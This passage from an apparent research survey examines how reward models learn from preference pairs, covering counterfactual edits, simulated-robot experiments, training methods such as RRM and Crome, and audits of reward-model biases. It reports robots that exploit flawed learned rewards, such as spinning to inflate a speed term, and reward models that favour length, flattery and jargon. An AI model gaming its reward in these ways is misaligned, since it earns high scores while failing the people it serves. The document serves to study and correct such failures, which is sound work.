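Training on insertions improved accuracy on insertions by more than four points but lowered it by seven on word swaps and 14 on negation. Training on phrase swaps lowered accuracy on the other categories less, probably because phrase swaps are a broad category that overlaps with them.

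The negation test had only 80 examples, so the 14-point gap is about 11 examples. Joshi and He also repeated the experiment with different samples of the data. Models trained on insertions still did worse than models trained on unedited data on negation (57.8% against 66.8%) and on word swaps (71.1% against 75.1%). But models trained on word swaps did better than models trained on unedited data on every test. Word swaps are the edits closest to a one-token substitution, so the evidence that such substitutions harm a classifier is weak.

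The harm also disappeared when edits were a small part of the data. With 7,000 training examples, 10% of them edits, the model trained with insertions matched the baseline trained on unedited data on negation and did slightly better on word swaps. Accuracy on MNLI rose when Joshi and He mixed in more types of edit while keeping the training set the same size.

Small edits make it easier to see what changed, but they may be part of the problem because they limit how much a rewrite can vary. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to rewrite film reviews with the opposite sentiment, requiring it only to keep the main concepts. Sentiment classifiers trained on these looser rewrites did better than those trained on automatic minimal edits on nearly every test, and better than those trained on human edits on most tests from outside film reviews.

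### What carries over to preference pairs

A classifier is trained on the original and the edited sentence as separate examples. The word "two" appears in both with opposite labels, which is evidence that it doesn't affect the label. A reward model is trained on the two versions as a pair. If the model is linear, the shared word cancels, so the pair provides no evidence about numbers.

That removes the main mechanism in Joshi and He's analysis, but a weaker version can appear when developers mix edited pairs with ordinary ones. Suppose the chosen response in every ordinary pair is both truer and clearer, with Δφ = (1, 1), and a program adds pairs that differ only in truth, with Δφ = (1, 0). Gradient descent from zero on the ordinary pairs alone gives truth and clarity equal weights. Adding the edited pairs makes the truth weight grow faster. Truth then explains more of the ordinary preferences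 too, leaving less for clarity to explain, and clarity's share of the total weight shrinks toward zero as training continues.

This happens because the labels record only which response won. If the developer knew how often labellers preferred each response, the edited pairs would determine the truth weight, and the ordinary pairs would determine the sum of the truth and clarity weights. Subtracting the first from the second would give the clarity weight, so the edited pairs would help the developer measure it even though they never change clarity.

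Regular patterns in the edits are as harmful in preference pairs as in classification. Joshi and He found that SNLI examples containing a negation word were more likely to be contradictions in the edited data than in the original data, where the association already existed. Models trained on the edited data scored 49.6% on the "false is not true" test, compared with 57.5% for models trained on unedited data. A program that makes responses false by inserting "not" would similarly associate the word with rejection, because it appears only in the rejected response and its effect doesn't cancel when the two responses are compared.

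The cancellation is also less exact in a neural network than in a linear model. Changing one word changes the network's internal representation of the words after it, so training on the pair may affect how the model treats words that both responses share.

### Accurate reward models that mislead robots

Many controlled experiments in preference learning use simulated robots. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) used a known reward to compute preferences between pairs of recorded robot movements. They trained a reward model on 52,326 pairs, then used reinforcement learning to train a robot on the model's scores. For comparison, they trained another robot directly on the known reward.

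| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Robot's success, learned reward | Robot's success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The reward models gave the failing robots' behaviour higher scores than that of the successful ones. The fault therefore lay in the learned rewards, not in the reinforcement learning, which had produced behaviour that scored well.

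In the reaching task, the true reward depended only on the distance to the target and the effort used, but the reward model also received distractor features, such as joint angles and speeds. Faster movement went with slightly higher reward in the training data, and the model gave speed a small positive weight. This weight did little harm on test pairs drawn from the same kind of movements. But the robot could move much faster than the recorded movements, so it folded its arm and spun so fast that the speed term outweighed the other terms in the learned reward. The robot did better as Tien and colleagues removed more distractors.

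Removing distractors did not help in the feeding task, where the main error involved a relevant feature, the signed distance between spoon and mouth. Nearly all the recorded movements approached from the front, so a lower signed distance almost always meant a closer spoon. The reward model learned the wrong relationship between this distance and reward, and the robot learned to keep moving the spoon towards the patient's head and even behind it. Similarly, if every edited pair in a text dataset shortens a rambling answer, a reward model may learn that shorter is always better.

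Increasing the number of pairs from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate from 5.7% to 60.3% in feeding, but only from 4.0% to 10.0% in reaching and from 0% to 1.3% in scratching. Tien and colleagues also tried adding pairs that included the robot's own latest behaviour, over 50 rounds of retraining. The theory recommends roughly this, since the new pairs cover the cases where the reward is wrong. Test error was again very low, but the robot still performed poorly. Tien and colleagues describe this trial as preliminary, and it doesn't show that a larger or better-chosen set of new pairs would fail.

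They also simulated labellers who make mistakes at the rate the Bradley–Terry model predicts. These mistakes made the robots perform worse, even though the reward models' test accuracy was as high as before or higher. In theory, such mistakes are useful because a reward model can learn from how often they occur, but the theory assumes unlimited labels. Here fewer than 3% of the labels were wrong, which gave the reward models little chance to learn this way.

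A separate comparison tested the effect of features that the labeller can see but the reward model can't. When the reward model had all the information behind the preferences, the feeding robot succeeded 97.3% of the time. When the reward model had no information about the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and success fell to 4.0%. A robot trained on the true reward with the same limited view succeeded 99.0% of the time, so the missing information was needed only to learn what the preferences were about, not to do the task. A reward model that can't check facts is in a similar position when labellers prefer true answers.

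### When the wrong goal depends on chance

In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built six simple grid-world tasks with planted spurious cues. In three of them, an agent must reach a goal square while carrying a glass of water. The water ripples when the agent moves and calms when it stops. In recordings where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops, calm water indicates success, even though it would also be calm if the agent stopped anywhere else.

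The reward model learned the goal in some runs and the calm water in others. In the version with lava on the grid, ordinary training gave an average return of 8.7 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 12.8. Chen and colleagues attribute the differences between methods mainly to how often each method's runs learned the spurious goal. In a set of 25 runs, ordinary training failed six times. The runs may have differed in both their sampled pairs and their random starting weights, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

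The new method picks informative recordings and ranks them, giving the same position to recordings that the labeller considers equally good. The ranking provides labels for pairs that nobody compared. The method failed in two of 25 runs, which is suggestive but not conclusive (p = 0.08). Ordinary training still failed in some runs with six times as many preference pairs as the new method started with, and needed ten times as many to become about as consistent. The recordings probably included some cases where the cue and the goal did not coincide, so more data could eventually enable the model to tell them apart.

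### The same pairs, two kinds of reward model

These experiments varied the data, whereas *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) kept the data, the loss and the starting language model the same and changed only how the model computes its score. An explicit reward model computes its score from the internal representation of the whole response, while an implicit one uses DPO's score, which is based on the response's probability.

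One of their theorems concerns responses that are a single token long. It assumes that training changes only the final layer and leaves the internal representations fixed. In an implicit model, each token in the vocabulary has its own row of weights in that layer, and the token's probability depends on the product of its row and the representation of the prompt. Take the prompt about Australia's capital, with "Canberra" chosen over "Sydney". The loss depends on

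ln π(Canberra) − ln π(Sydney),

in which the normalising term cancels. Gradient descent therefore raises the score of the "Canberra" row for this prompt, lowers that of the "Sydney" row, and leaves every other row exactly as it was.

When the prompt asks for the capital of Turkey and the two answers are "Ankara" and "Istanbul", the implicit model gives both the same reward, because training has not changed either token's row. Its accuracy on tokens absent from training stays at 50%, however many pairs it trains on and however good its internal representations are.

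An explicit model can generalize better to new words. Its weights move along the difference between the representations of the two complete responses, "Canberra" minus "Sydney". If "Ankara" differs from "Istanbul" in a similar direction, the model will prefer "Ankara". But that direction could represent truth or being the less famous city, and either would give the right answer for Turkey. The explicit model has no better evidence of which one the original preference was based on.

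The theorem covers only one-token responses, not every pair that differs by one token. In a longer response, training also changes the probabilities of the words after the swap, so it can affect the rows of other tokens. This can make matters worse, because raising the probability of a chosen word where it fits lowers the probability of other words that fit equally well, including synonyms.

Razin and colleagues found this effect in an experiment on responses that agree or disagree with a statement. They wrote four responses that agreed, which were always labeled as preferred, and four that disagreed. Both kinds of reward model ranked these responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still right 100% of the time, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time. Accuracy that far below chance means the implicit models had learned to prefer disagreement when the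 responses were reworded.

The differences were smaller with ordinary preference data and did not always favour explicit models. The table gives average accuracy over six language models, each trained on UltraFeedback or on RewardMATH, a set of mathematics problems.

| Training data and test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, same kind of data | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback, reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
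| UltraFeedback, mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH, same kind of data | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH, other mathematics | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH, chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit models trained on UltraFeedback did ten points better on mathematics and code, but Razin and colleagues did not establish why. They did rule out one popular explanation for implicit models' weaknesses, that these models must learn to write good answers in order to recognise them. Implicit models recognised correct routes through a network 99.3% of the time in one puzzle without ever producing a correct route.

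Much of the work on near-identical pairs uses DPO, so its results may not apply to explicit reward models trained on the same pairs. For example, a failure to generalise from one city name to another might come from DPO's implicit score rather than from the pairs.

### What the learner brings

When preference pairs leave several possible reasons for the preference, the one a model learns depends on how it is trained, including the type of score and the training method. For example, DPO's robustness in the mathematics tasks of Shuieh and colleagues did not carry over to questions about documents, where ordinary fine-tuning mostly did better.

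Even random starting weights affect a reward model's scores. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten scoring layers on one shared language model with the same preference data. The ten sets of scores differed by more than an added constant, which preferences can never determine. The linear theory would predict this, since each scoring layer keeps its starting weights in any direction that the feature differences don't cover.

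The pretrained language model that a reward model is built on matters more. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models that performed almost equally well on familiar data. They disagreed on unfamiliar data, particularly when their language models came from pretraining runs with different random seeds. The paper concludes that preference labels don't fully determine the reward for such data. If a developer trains several reward models from one language model, checking whether they agree may therefore miss errors they all inherited from it.

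Some of these inherited tendencies favour recognisable kinds of text. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models rank text from their own base model somewhat higher than other reward models do, even after separating them by training data. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma differed in how much they favoured words about agency, such as achievement, over words about communion, such as care for others. Training both on the same preference data narrowed the gap, and more data narrowed it further. But in another pair of Llama and Gemma reward models, trained with a method designed to preserve more of the base model, a large gap remained after more than 630,000 preferences.

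## Training trials: adding edited pairs to reward-model data

Several research groups have tried to change what a reward model responds to by adding edited or rearranged pairs to its training data. Unlike the hotel and robot experiments, these trials use ordinary preference data, so nobody knows the true reward. The researchers mostly judge success by benchmarks such as RewardBench, which measures how often a model picks the better of two responses to each of 2,985 prompts.

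Most of the edits in these trials are much longer than one token. They rewrite sentences or whole responses, and one method replaces the response with one written for another prompt.

### Responses borrowed from other prompts

In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) made new pairs entirely from existing responses. For each prompt, they borrowed the responses from two other randomly chosen examples and set the labels by rule. A response written for the prompt beats a borrowed one, and two borrowed responses tie. Each original pair yields 14 new ones, eight with a winner and six ties.

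Each response in the dataset appears in eight pairs that have a winner, winning four and losing four. As with the balanced city names, the model cannot lower its average loss on these pairs by using a property of the response alone, such as length, bold type or a stock phrase. It has to compare the response with the prompt.

Liu and colleagues claim to prove that training on these pairs removes any effect of such properties on the predicted preference, but this claim is too strong. A reward model could give off-topic responses a score of 0 and on-topic responses a score of 10 plus a bonus for length. It would fit the ties and rank on-topic responses above borrowed ones, but still score the longer of two on-topic responses higher. The borrowed pairs are evidence against a length bonus that applies to all responses, but they are compatible with one that applies only to on-topic responses.

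In practice, the method reduced the reliance on length. Liu and colleagues started with Google's Gemma-2-9b-it and 700,000 preference pairs. The chosen response was the longer one in about 60% of these pairs. They added only the new pairs that an ordinarily trained model misjudged by a wide enough margin, bringing the total to 2.4 million. When they used the resulting model to pick the best of eight responses, its picks averaged 1,770 characters, compared with 3,072 for the ordinary model's picks.

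Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. The largest gain was in the Chat Hard category, from 51.5% to 65.6%, but accuracy in the reasoning category fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. Liu and colleagues suggest that irrelevant features affect mathematics and code less, which would explain why accuracy there did not improve, but not why it fell by four points.

The ties contributed little. Liu and colleagues trained language models with DPO on the preferences of each version and compared their answers with GPT-4's. The length-adjusted win rate was 52.5% with the ties and 51.7% without them. On MT-Bench, the version without ties did slightly better.

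### Editing one quality at a time

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes Crome, a method that comes closer to using minimal pairs. For each prompt, a language model names five qualities that a good answer should have, such as accuracy or conciseness. It then rewrites the better answer to make it worse on one quality, or the worse answer to make it better on one. Crome pairs each rewrite with its original and labels the better of the two as preferred. It also places two answers under an unrelated question and labels them as tied.

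Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) started from about 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs and used Gemini 2.0 Flash for the naming and rewriting. They discarded new pairs that an ordinary reward model already judged correctly and confidently, which left a training set about 3.5 times the original size. In the 2025 preprint, they reported gains over RRM of up to 5.4 points on RewardBench, 13.2 on safety and 7.2 on reasoning. The figures in the published version are 5.3, 12.4 and 7.1.

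Those gains, like the RRM results above, come from a pairwise model, which takes both responses together and predicts which is better. The usual kind of reward model scores each response separately, and its average gain over RRM was 2.0 points. The table shows RewardBench accuracy for both kinds. All the models are built on Gemma-2-9b-it.

| Model and training data | Average | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
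|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, original data | 81.2% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% |
| Pairwise, RRM | 82.5% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% |
| Pairwise, Crome | 87.8% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% |
| Separate scores, original data | 79.1% | 58.9% | 69.3% | 91.2% |
| Separate scores, RRM | 83.5% | 69.2% | 73.1% | 94.4% |
| Separate scores, Crome | 85.5% | 65.8% | 84.1% | 95.7% |

When the models scored each response separately, nearly all of Crome's advantage over RRM was in safety, and it did worse than RRM on Chat Hard. The advantage was 2.6 points on another base model, Qwen2.5-7B, and 5.5 on the smaller Gemma-2-2B, each from a single training run. More data alone doesn't explain the pairwise result, since giving RRM 50% more pairs left its average at 82.6%. Better original data narrowed the gap. With 20,000 prompts from Skywork, a stronger preference dataset, RRM averaged 88.6% over the four categories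 and Crome averaged 90.4%.

The clearest sign that a reward model has learned to rely on different features comes from the RewardBench pairs in which the correct response is at least 100 tokens shorter than the incorrect one. The ordinary pairwise model got 63.5% of these right, RRM 67.7% and Crome 83.2%. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, Crome was slightly less accurate than the ordinary model, as expected if the features it suppresses help to predict UltraFeedback's labels.

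Some weaknesses remained or got worse. On RewardBench 2, Crome raised accuracy on factual questions from 58.7% to 65.3%, but lowered it on mathematics from 63.9% to 61.8% and on following precise instructions from 33.8% to 31.9%. Srivastava and colleagues also used reWordBench, which alters RewardBench's texts in ways that shouldn't change which response is better, and Crome beat RRM on 21 of the 23 alterations. But Crome did 31 points worse than RRM on the alteration that added a copy of each response's code to the end of the other's, where the copy would never run.

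### Which of the added pairs helped?

Crome adds both edited pairs and ties, and Srivastava and colleagues tested them separately. With the edited pairs alone, the pairwise model scored 3.5 points above RRM on RewardBench. Adding the unrelated-question ties raised the lead to 5.4 points, so most of the benefit came from the edits.

Srivastava and colleagues also tried two other kinds of tie. One paired an answer with a paraphrase of itself, and the other paired the better answer with a version of the worse answer rewritten to match the better one's content. They write that every kind of tie improved on the edited pairs alone, but their charts show that not every kind did.

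| Added pairs | RewardBench, gain over RRM | reWordBench, gain over RRM |
|---|---|---|
| Edits only | 3.5 | 9.2 |
| Edits and unrelated-question ties | 5.4 | 8.1 |
| Edits and paraphrase ties | 3.3 | 9.9 |
| Edits and matched-content ties | 3.4 | 12.5 |

The matched-content ties most resemble the tied pairs in Moya and colleagues' theory, because both answers address the question about equally well and differ mainly in style. They helped most on the style-robustness test. The unrelated-question ties slightly reduced that robustness. Their advantage on RewardBench came largely from Chat Hard, where training on edits alone had left the model seven points below RRM.

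### When an edit changes more than it should

In one of Crome's examples, a user asks about two causes of global warming, and the language model rewrites a weak answer to make it more accurate. The new version explains how greenhouse gases trap heat and how darker land absorbs more radiation. It may well be more accurate, but it is also more detailed and more technical. A reward model could lower its loss on this pair by rewarding any of these properties.

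Srivastava and colleagues accept that some irrelevant features may change along with the intended one, and they list imperfect isolation among the preprint's limitations. Their theorem, however, assumes that editing a relevant quality leaves every irrelevant feature unchanged, an assumption the global-warming edit violates. Under this assumption and several others, the number of irrelevant features hardly affects how many edited pairs are needed.

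The unrelated-question ties are meant to correct for this. Suppose an edit makes an answer more accurate and longer. When both versions are paired with an unrelated question, neither is a useful answer, but one is still longer. Labeling them a tie therefore pushes the weight on length toward zero, as the tie between "big" and "large" did for familiarity. This works if length has the same weight in relevant and irrelevant answers. The ties would also fail to correct the reward model that gives a length bonus only to on-topic responses.

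Using several kinds of edit probably helps more. An edit for conciseness usually makes the better answer shorter, while an edit for accuracy often makes it longer. With both in the data, length no longer consistently predicts which answer is better. The same principle applies to Ahuja and colleagues' overlapping shifts, in which imperfect edits are informative if they change properties in different combinations.

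### Penalising features that people sometimes like

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, took the opposite approach and exaggerated features that a reward model shouldn't overvalue: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They first tested four finished reward models trained on Skywork data. For each feature, GPT-4o rewrote answers to 100 questions to exaggerate it, then rewrote the results to tone it down. Three people compared the two versions of each answer, except for vagueness, which the researchers judged themselves because the questions needed expertise.

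The models favoured the exaggerated version in more than 60% of cases on average, and disagreed with the human majority in 39.4%. They preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people. The models nearly always favoured lists, but so did the people.

The training data partly explain the models' preference for lists and jargon. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, when only one response was formatted as a list, labellers had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one response used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time, a small imbalance that seems to have grown in the models.

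To retrain the models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither response contained the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, and kept the label. They used 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature. The chosen response was already better before the edit, so these are not minimal pairs.

Adding jargon to the rejected response of an existing pair gives a weaker and less specific training signal than pairing a response with a copy that differs only in jargon. Suppose a reward model scores the chosen response 3 higher than the rejected one and wrongly gives jargon a bonus of 1. Adding jargon to the rejected response reduces the lead to 2, so the slope of the loss with respect to the lead has size 0.12, and training reinforces every difference between the two responses. If the pair instead contained the same response with and without jargon, the model would wrongly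 score the version with jargon 1 higher. The slope would then have size 0.73, and nearly all of the training update would act against the jargon bonus.

Retraining lowered the average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, with almost no change on RewardBench. The table gives the change for each feature in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals for disagreement.

| Feature | Preference for exaggerated version | Disagreement with people |
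|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Flattery | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Lists | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

The average improvement comes entirely from jargon and vagueness. For the other features, the intervals are too wide to show whether disagreement rose or fell. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the increases in disagreement to overcorrection, since the original models already favored lists about as much as people did and favored flattery less. Every edited pair labels the response with the feature as worse, so the pairs can train a model to score lists lower but not to recognize when a list is appropriate.

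A model may favour a feature as often as people do, but in the wrong cases. After joint training on length, jargon and vagueness, the models preferred jargon just over 23% of the time, close to the human rate of 20.9%. If the models and people chose independently at those rates, they would disagree about 34% of the time. Joint training cut disagreement on jargon by 15.1 points from a starting level above 50%, so about 35% or more remained. The models had learned roughly how often people prefer jargon, but there was little sign that they had learned in which cases people prefer it.

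### Making the lengths equal

In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) sampled 50,000 pairs whose preferred response was clearly longer, and had GPT-4o-mini write versions of each response with the same content but a different length. If a reward model preferred a long response A to a short response B, but preferred B once A was cut to about B's length, they inferred that length had driven the first choice. By this test, length had driven the choice in 47.4% of the pairs.

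They then trained reward models to prefer B to the shortened A, and to prefer an original response to a version of similar length with worse content, such as one with details removed.

The labels for the first kind of pair are questionable. Kim and colleagues discarded the dataset's original labels and used a reference reward model's choices instead. A reversed choice shows that the reference model is sensitive to the edit, but not that B is the better answer. The shortening may also have removed something useful. A classifier checked whether the edits preserved the meaning, but it rejected well under 1% of them, so either GPT-4o-mini was very reliable or the check was lenient.

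Kim and colleagues trained OpenLLaMA-3B, an older and fairly small language model. The table compares an existing reward model with three retrained ones. The middle column is based only on pairs in which people preferred a clearly shorter response.

| Reward model | People preferred the shorter response | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model | 24.9% | 48.6% |
| Existing model, all weights retrained | 49.3% | 50.6% |
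| Existing model, light retraining | 24.8% | 49.7% |
| Trained from the plain language model | 50.8% | 48.6% |

Guessing would give 50% in both columns. Full retraining therefore removed a harmful preference for length but did not replace it with anything reliable, at least on these two tests. The results were slightly better on RewardBench 2, where full retraining raised accuracy on factual questions from 36.4% to 46.1%. Guessing among the four responses would give 25%.

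The light retraining, which adjusts only a small set of added weights, did not change the preference for length. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the limits of partial retraining. The linear theory suggests another reason, which is that the two responses in each new pair are matched in length, so the length entry in Δφ is close to zero and the pairs barely change its weight. Retraining all the weights may have changed the length weight as a side effect, while the model trained from the plain language model could not have learned a length preference from these pairs.

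Reinforcement learning still worked better with the fully retrained reward model. The resulting language model beat Llama-2-7B-chat in 37.2% of comparisons after adjusting for length, compared with 19.0% when the existing reward model was used. Its answers were also about half as long. Without the adjustment, the win rate rose only from 28.5% to 32.6%. It is unclear why a reward model so close to chance on RewardBench produced better results, but much of the improvement may have come from no longer rewarding padding.

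### Using edits without labelling them

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, avoid the question of how to label an edited response by never training on one. A program makes surface changes to the chosen response, such as removing formatting or stock phrases, and checks that the text stays close to the original. The reward model in training then scores the edited version. If its lead over the rejected response changes a lot, the original pair gets less weight in the loss:

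weight = max(0.1, 1 − s),

where s is the average change in the lead, plus a penalty if the edit reverses the ranking. Suppose the chosen response scores 1.2, the rejected one 0.2, and the chosen one without its bold type 0.9. The lead falls by 0.3, so the pair gets a weight of 0.7. If the edited version scored only 0.1, the ranking would reverse and the weight would drop to the minimum.

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on HelpSteer3's preference data and tested them on RM-Bench, where the worse response in each hard pair has the more attractive style. Overall accuracy rose from 69.0% to 73.1% for the smaller model and from 72.2% to 74.2% for the larger one. On the hard pairs, it rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for the smaller model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for the larger one. As in the length study, much of the gain came from bringing a model misled by style back up to chance. On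 RewardBench 2, the smaller model gained 2.6 points and the larger one 0.1.

The weights have to be updated as the model learns. When Liu and colleagues computed them once, before training, the smaller model's overall accuracy fell to 66.4%, lower than with ordinary training. Computing them once after a short warm-up gave 67.7%, and updating them throughout gave the full 73.1%. They argue that a model's preferences are not settled before training, so early measurements flag the wrong pairs. Moya, Matlia and colleagues relied on a similar idea when they selected ties by the current model's score differences.

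However, reweighting cannot supply missing evidence, because it leaves the span of the pairs' feature differences unchanged. It can only influence which reason the model learns among those that fit the data. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that the edits sometimes remove useful information, in which case a model whose scores correctly reflect the missing information will learn less from a good pair.

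### Who supplies the reason?

The five methods differ in what they change and where their labels come from.

| Method | What changes | What should stay fixed | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM | The whole response | The prompt | Whether the response was written for the prompt |
| Crome, edited pairs | One named quality | All other qualities | The direction of the edit |
| Exaggerated features | One unwanted feature of the rejected response | The rest of the pair | The original label |
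| Equal lengths | Length or content | The other of the two | A reward model's reversed choice, or the direction of the edit |
| DynaCF | The chosen response's surface style | Its content | The original label, with a new weight |

None of these methods has a person compare an edited training response with its original. This matters most for Crome, where a language model selects which qualities count, makes the edit, and thereby sets the label. The original UltraFeedback labels also came from a language model, GPT-4. A reward model trained this way may learn to value accuracy because the editor built that preference into the training pairs, but the pairs contain no evidence that accuracy influenced any human labeller.

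Srivastava and colleagues checked whether Crome merely copies the editor's judgement. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 85.0% on RewardBench when asked directly for its preferences, while the reward model trained on its edits scored 87.9%. With a weaker editor, Gemma-3-27B, the figures were 83.0% and 85.2%. Having a language model write edits evidently makes better use of its knowledge than asking it for a verdict. But a reward model can outperform its editor and still have learned from it which qualities to reward, and the better editor also produced the better reward model.

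One can reply that edited pairs are meant to supply the reason. A developer who wants a reward model to favour true answers doesn't need to know why labellers preferred Canberra to Sydney, and some labellers may have had bad reasons. The developer can use an edited pair to teach the model which property should count, just as they can use a tied pair to teach it what to ignore.

This reply is convincing when the developer can state the reason and someone can check the edit, as with a date or a sum. It is weaker for qualities such as helpfulness or good judgement, because nobody can write down a formula for them and a language model's list of five qualities is only a rough substitute. The result for lists shows the risk. The editors assumed that adding a list makes an answer worse, but the people in the study mostly disagreed, and retraining, if anything, moved the models further from those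 people's judgements.

### Do closer pairs teach more?

The trials above don't test whether smaller edits work better than larger ones. The experiments in *DCRM* come closer, although they train language models with DPO, not separate reward models. Using preference datasets built from 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts, they compare each dataset's average ratio of reward gap to distance with the improvement it produced on AlpacaEval, a test of chat answers. The correlation was 0.59, compared with −0.51 for the number of differing tokens alone and 0.43 for the reward gap alone. Having fewer differing tokens therefore predicted improvement at least as well as having a larger reward gap.

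The datasets also differed in other ways. In the worst one, the chosen response always came from a stronger model and the rejected one from a weaker model. Training on it lowered the length-adjusted win rate of Llama-3.2-1B from 14.2% to 10.3%. The two source models differed consistently in style, such as how often they used emojis, and the trained model learned these differences. Large distances may therefore have been harmful mainly because they came with consistent differences in style.

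A second experiment controls for this better because it draws new pairs from the same pool of responses. Choosing pairs of Llama-3.2-1B's own responses by highest ratio instead of largest reward gap reduced the average distance from 434 tokens to 356. The average reward gap also shrank by about 15%, but performance improved, so getting closer pairs was worth a smaller difference in quality, at least in this range.

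Even after reselection, the paired responses in the closest dataset differed by 339 tokens on average. The improvement levelled off among the datasets with the highest ratios, which the paper attributes to flaws in the reward model that measures the gap. A one-token pair with a similar reward gap would have a far higher ratio than any of these datasets, so the results give little indication of whether shrinking the difference to one token would help further.

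## Audits: what finished reward models respond to

Auditors can also use preference pairs to test a reward model after training, by giving it two versions of a response and comparing their scores. This is much easier than studying labellers, because the model scores any text immediately. A single comparison gives a score difference that would take hundreds of human labels to estimate.

If a reward model scores "Canberra" 1.5 higher than "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, the auditor knows how this edit affects the score, but still not which of the properties it changed was responsible. The auditor's advantage is that they can make further edits that change the same properties in other combinations.

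### Every one-word answer

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, ran the audit closest to the one-token case. They gave ten open reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the answer. The models all ranked highly on RewardBench and were built on Google's Gemma 2 or a version of Meta's Llama 3. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, and any two one-token answers form a one-token pair, so the scores from each Llama 3 model cover about 8 billion pairs for this one prompt, more than labellers could ever supply.

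Scores differed considerably between models, even those from the same developer. One developer's Gemma-based model gave some of its highest scores to "love", "felicity", "wonder" and "sonder", an obscure word coined in 2012. The same developer's Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest and also gave high scores to "opportunity" and "discovery". The Gemma model's lowest-scoring tokens were mostly slurs and words about violence, while the Llama model's were mostly fragments of computer code. Christian and colleagues suggest that training for harmlessness had more effect on the Gemma model and training for helpfulness had more effect on the Llama model. This is hard to reconcile with a later paper from the same group, which reports that the two models were trained on the same preference data.

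A single prompt can't show whether a word scores badly because it is a poor answer or because the model penalises it regardless of the prompt. The audit therefore also included prompts for the best thing ever and the worst thing ever. Scores under "best" correlated closely with scores under "greatest". Negative words scored higher under "worst", as they should if the model is judging answers. But many tokens scored badly under both "best" and "worst", and a few, including "depends" and "impossible", scored well under both.

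The second prompt matters most for words about groups of people. "Homosexuals" scored near the bottom of the Llama model's list for the greatest thing ever, which could mean only that the word is a strange answer to the question. But a search for the Gemma model's lowest-scoring sequences of two or three tokens found the word "Jews" under both "greatest" and "worst". A model judging the answer should not penalise the same word under opposite prompts, so it was probably reacting to the word itself. Christian and colleagues suspect that such words appear disproportionately in unsafe or rejected training responses, but the training data is too poorly documented to check this easily.

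Framing also changed which distinctions the models made sharply. Under "greatest", eight of the ten models separated mildly positive words from very positive ones more than they separated degrees of negativity. Under "worst", the pattern reversed on average, though only five of the ten models showed the reversal individually.

Christian and colleagues also tested the effect of familiarity, which is confounded with truth in the capital-city questions. They checked whether common English words receive higher scores, first without and then with a control for each word's emotional tone, since positive words are more common. The table shows how many of the ten models had a statistically significant preference for common words.

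| Prompt | Frequency alone | Allowing for emotional tone |
|---|---|---|
| Best thing ever | 10 | 2 |
| Greatest thing ever | 8 | 5 |
| Worst thing ever | 7 | 8 |

They compare this to the mere-exposure effect, people's tendency to like what they have met before. For "best", most of the apparent preference for familiar words seems to have been a preference for positive ones. For "worst", positivity can't explain the effect, and most of the models do seem to favour familiar words. Leaving truth aside, a model with that tendency would slightly favour Sydney.

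For a human benchmark, they used EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. The data covered 1.8 million choices among more than 7,000 items. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. The average was 0.55 between two reward models, which means they ordered about 78% of pairs the same way, and 0.29 between a reward model and the visitors, or about 65% of pairs. Visitors ranked the item "Black people" around 200th, while the models ranked it 6,591st on average. The visitors are not a representative sample, and they saw pictures and answered a slightly different question, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to those differences.

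One-word answers to vague questions are also unlike most of a reward model's training data, so a low score for a stray piece of code may be weak evidence of how the model scores a paragraph.

### A preference older than the preference data

The follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined the source of the difference between "love" and "freedom". It used 54 versions of the prompt and psychologists' lists of words about agency, such as "freedom", and communion, such as "love". Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, Gemma-based reward models averaged five communion words and no agency words. Llama-based ones averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

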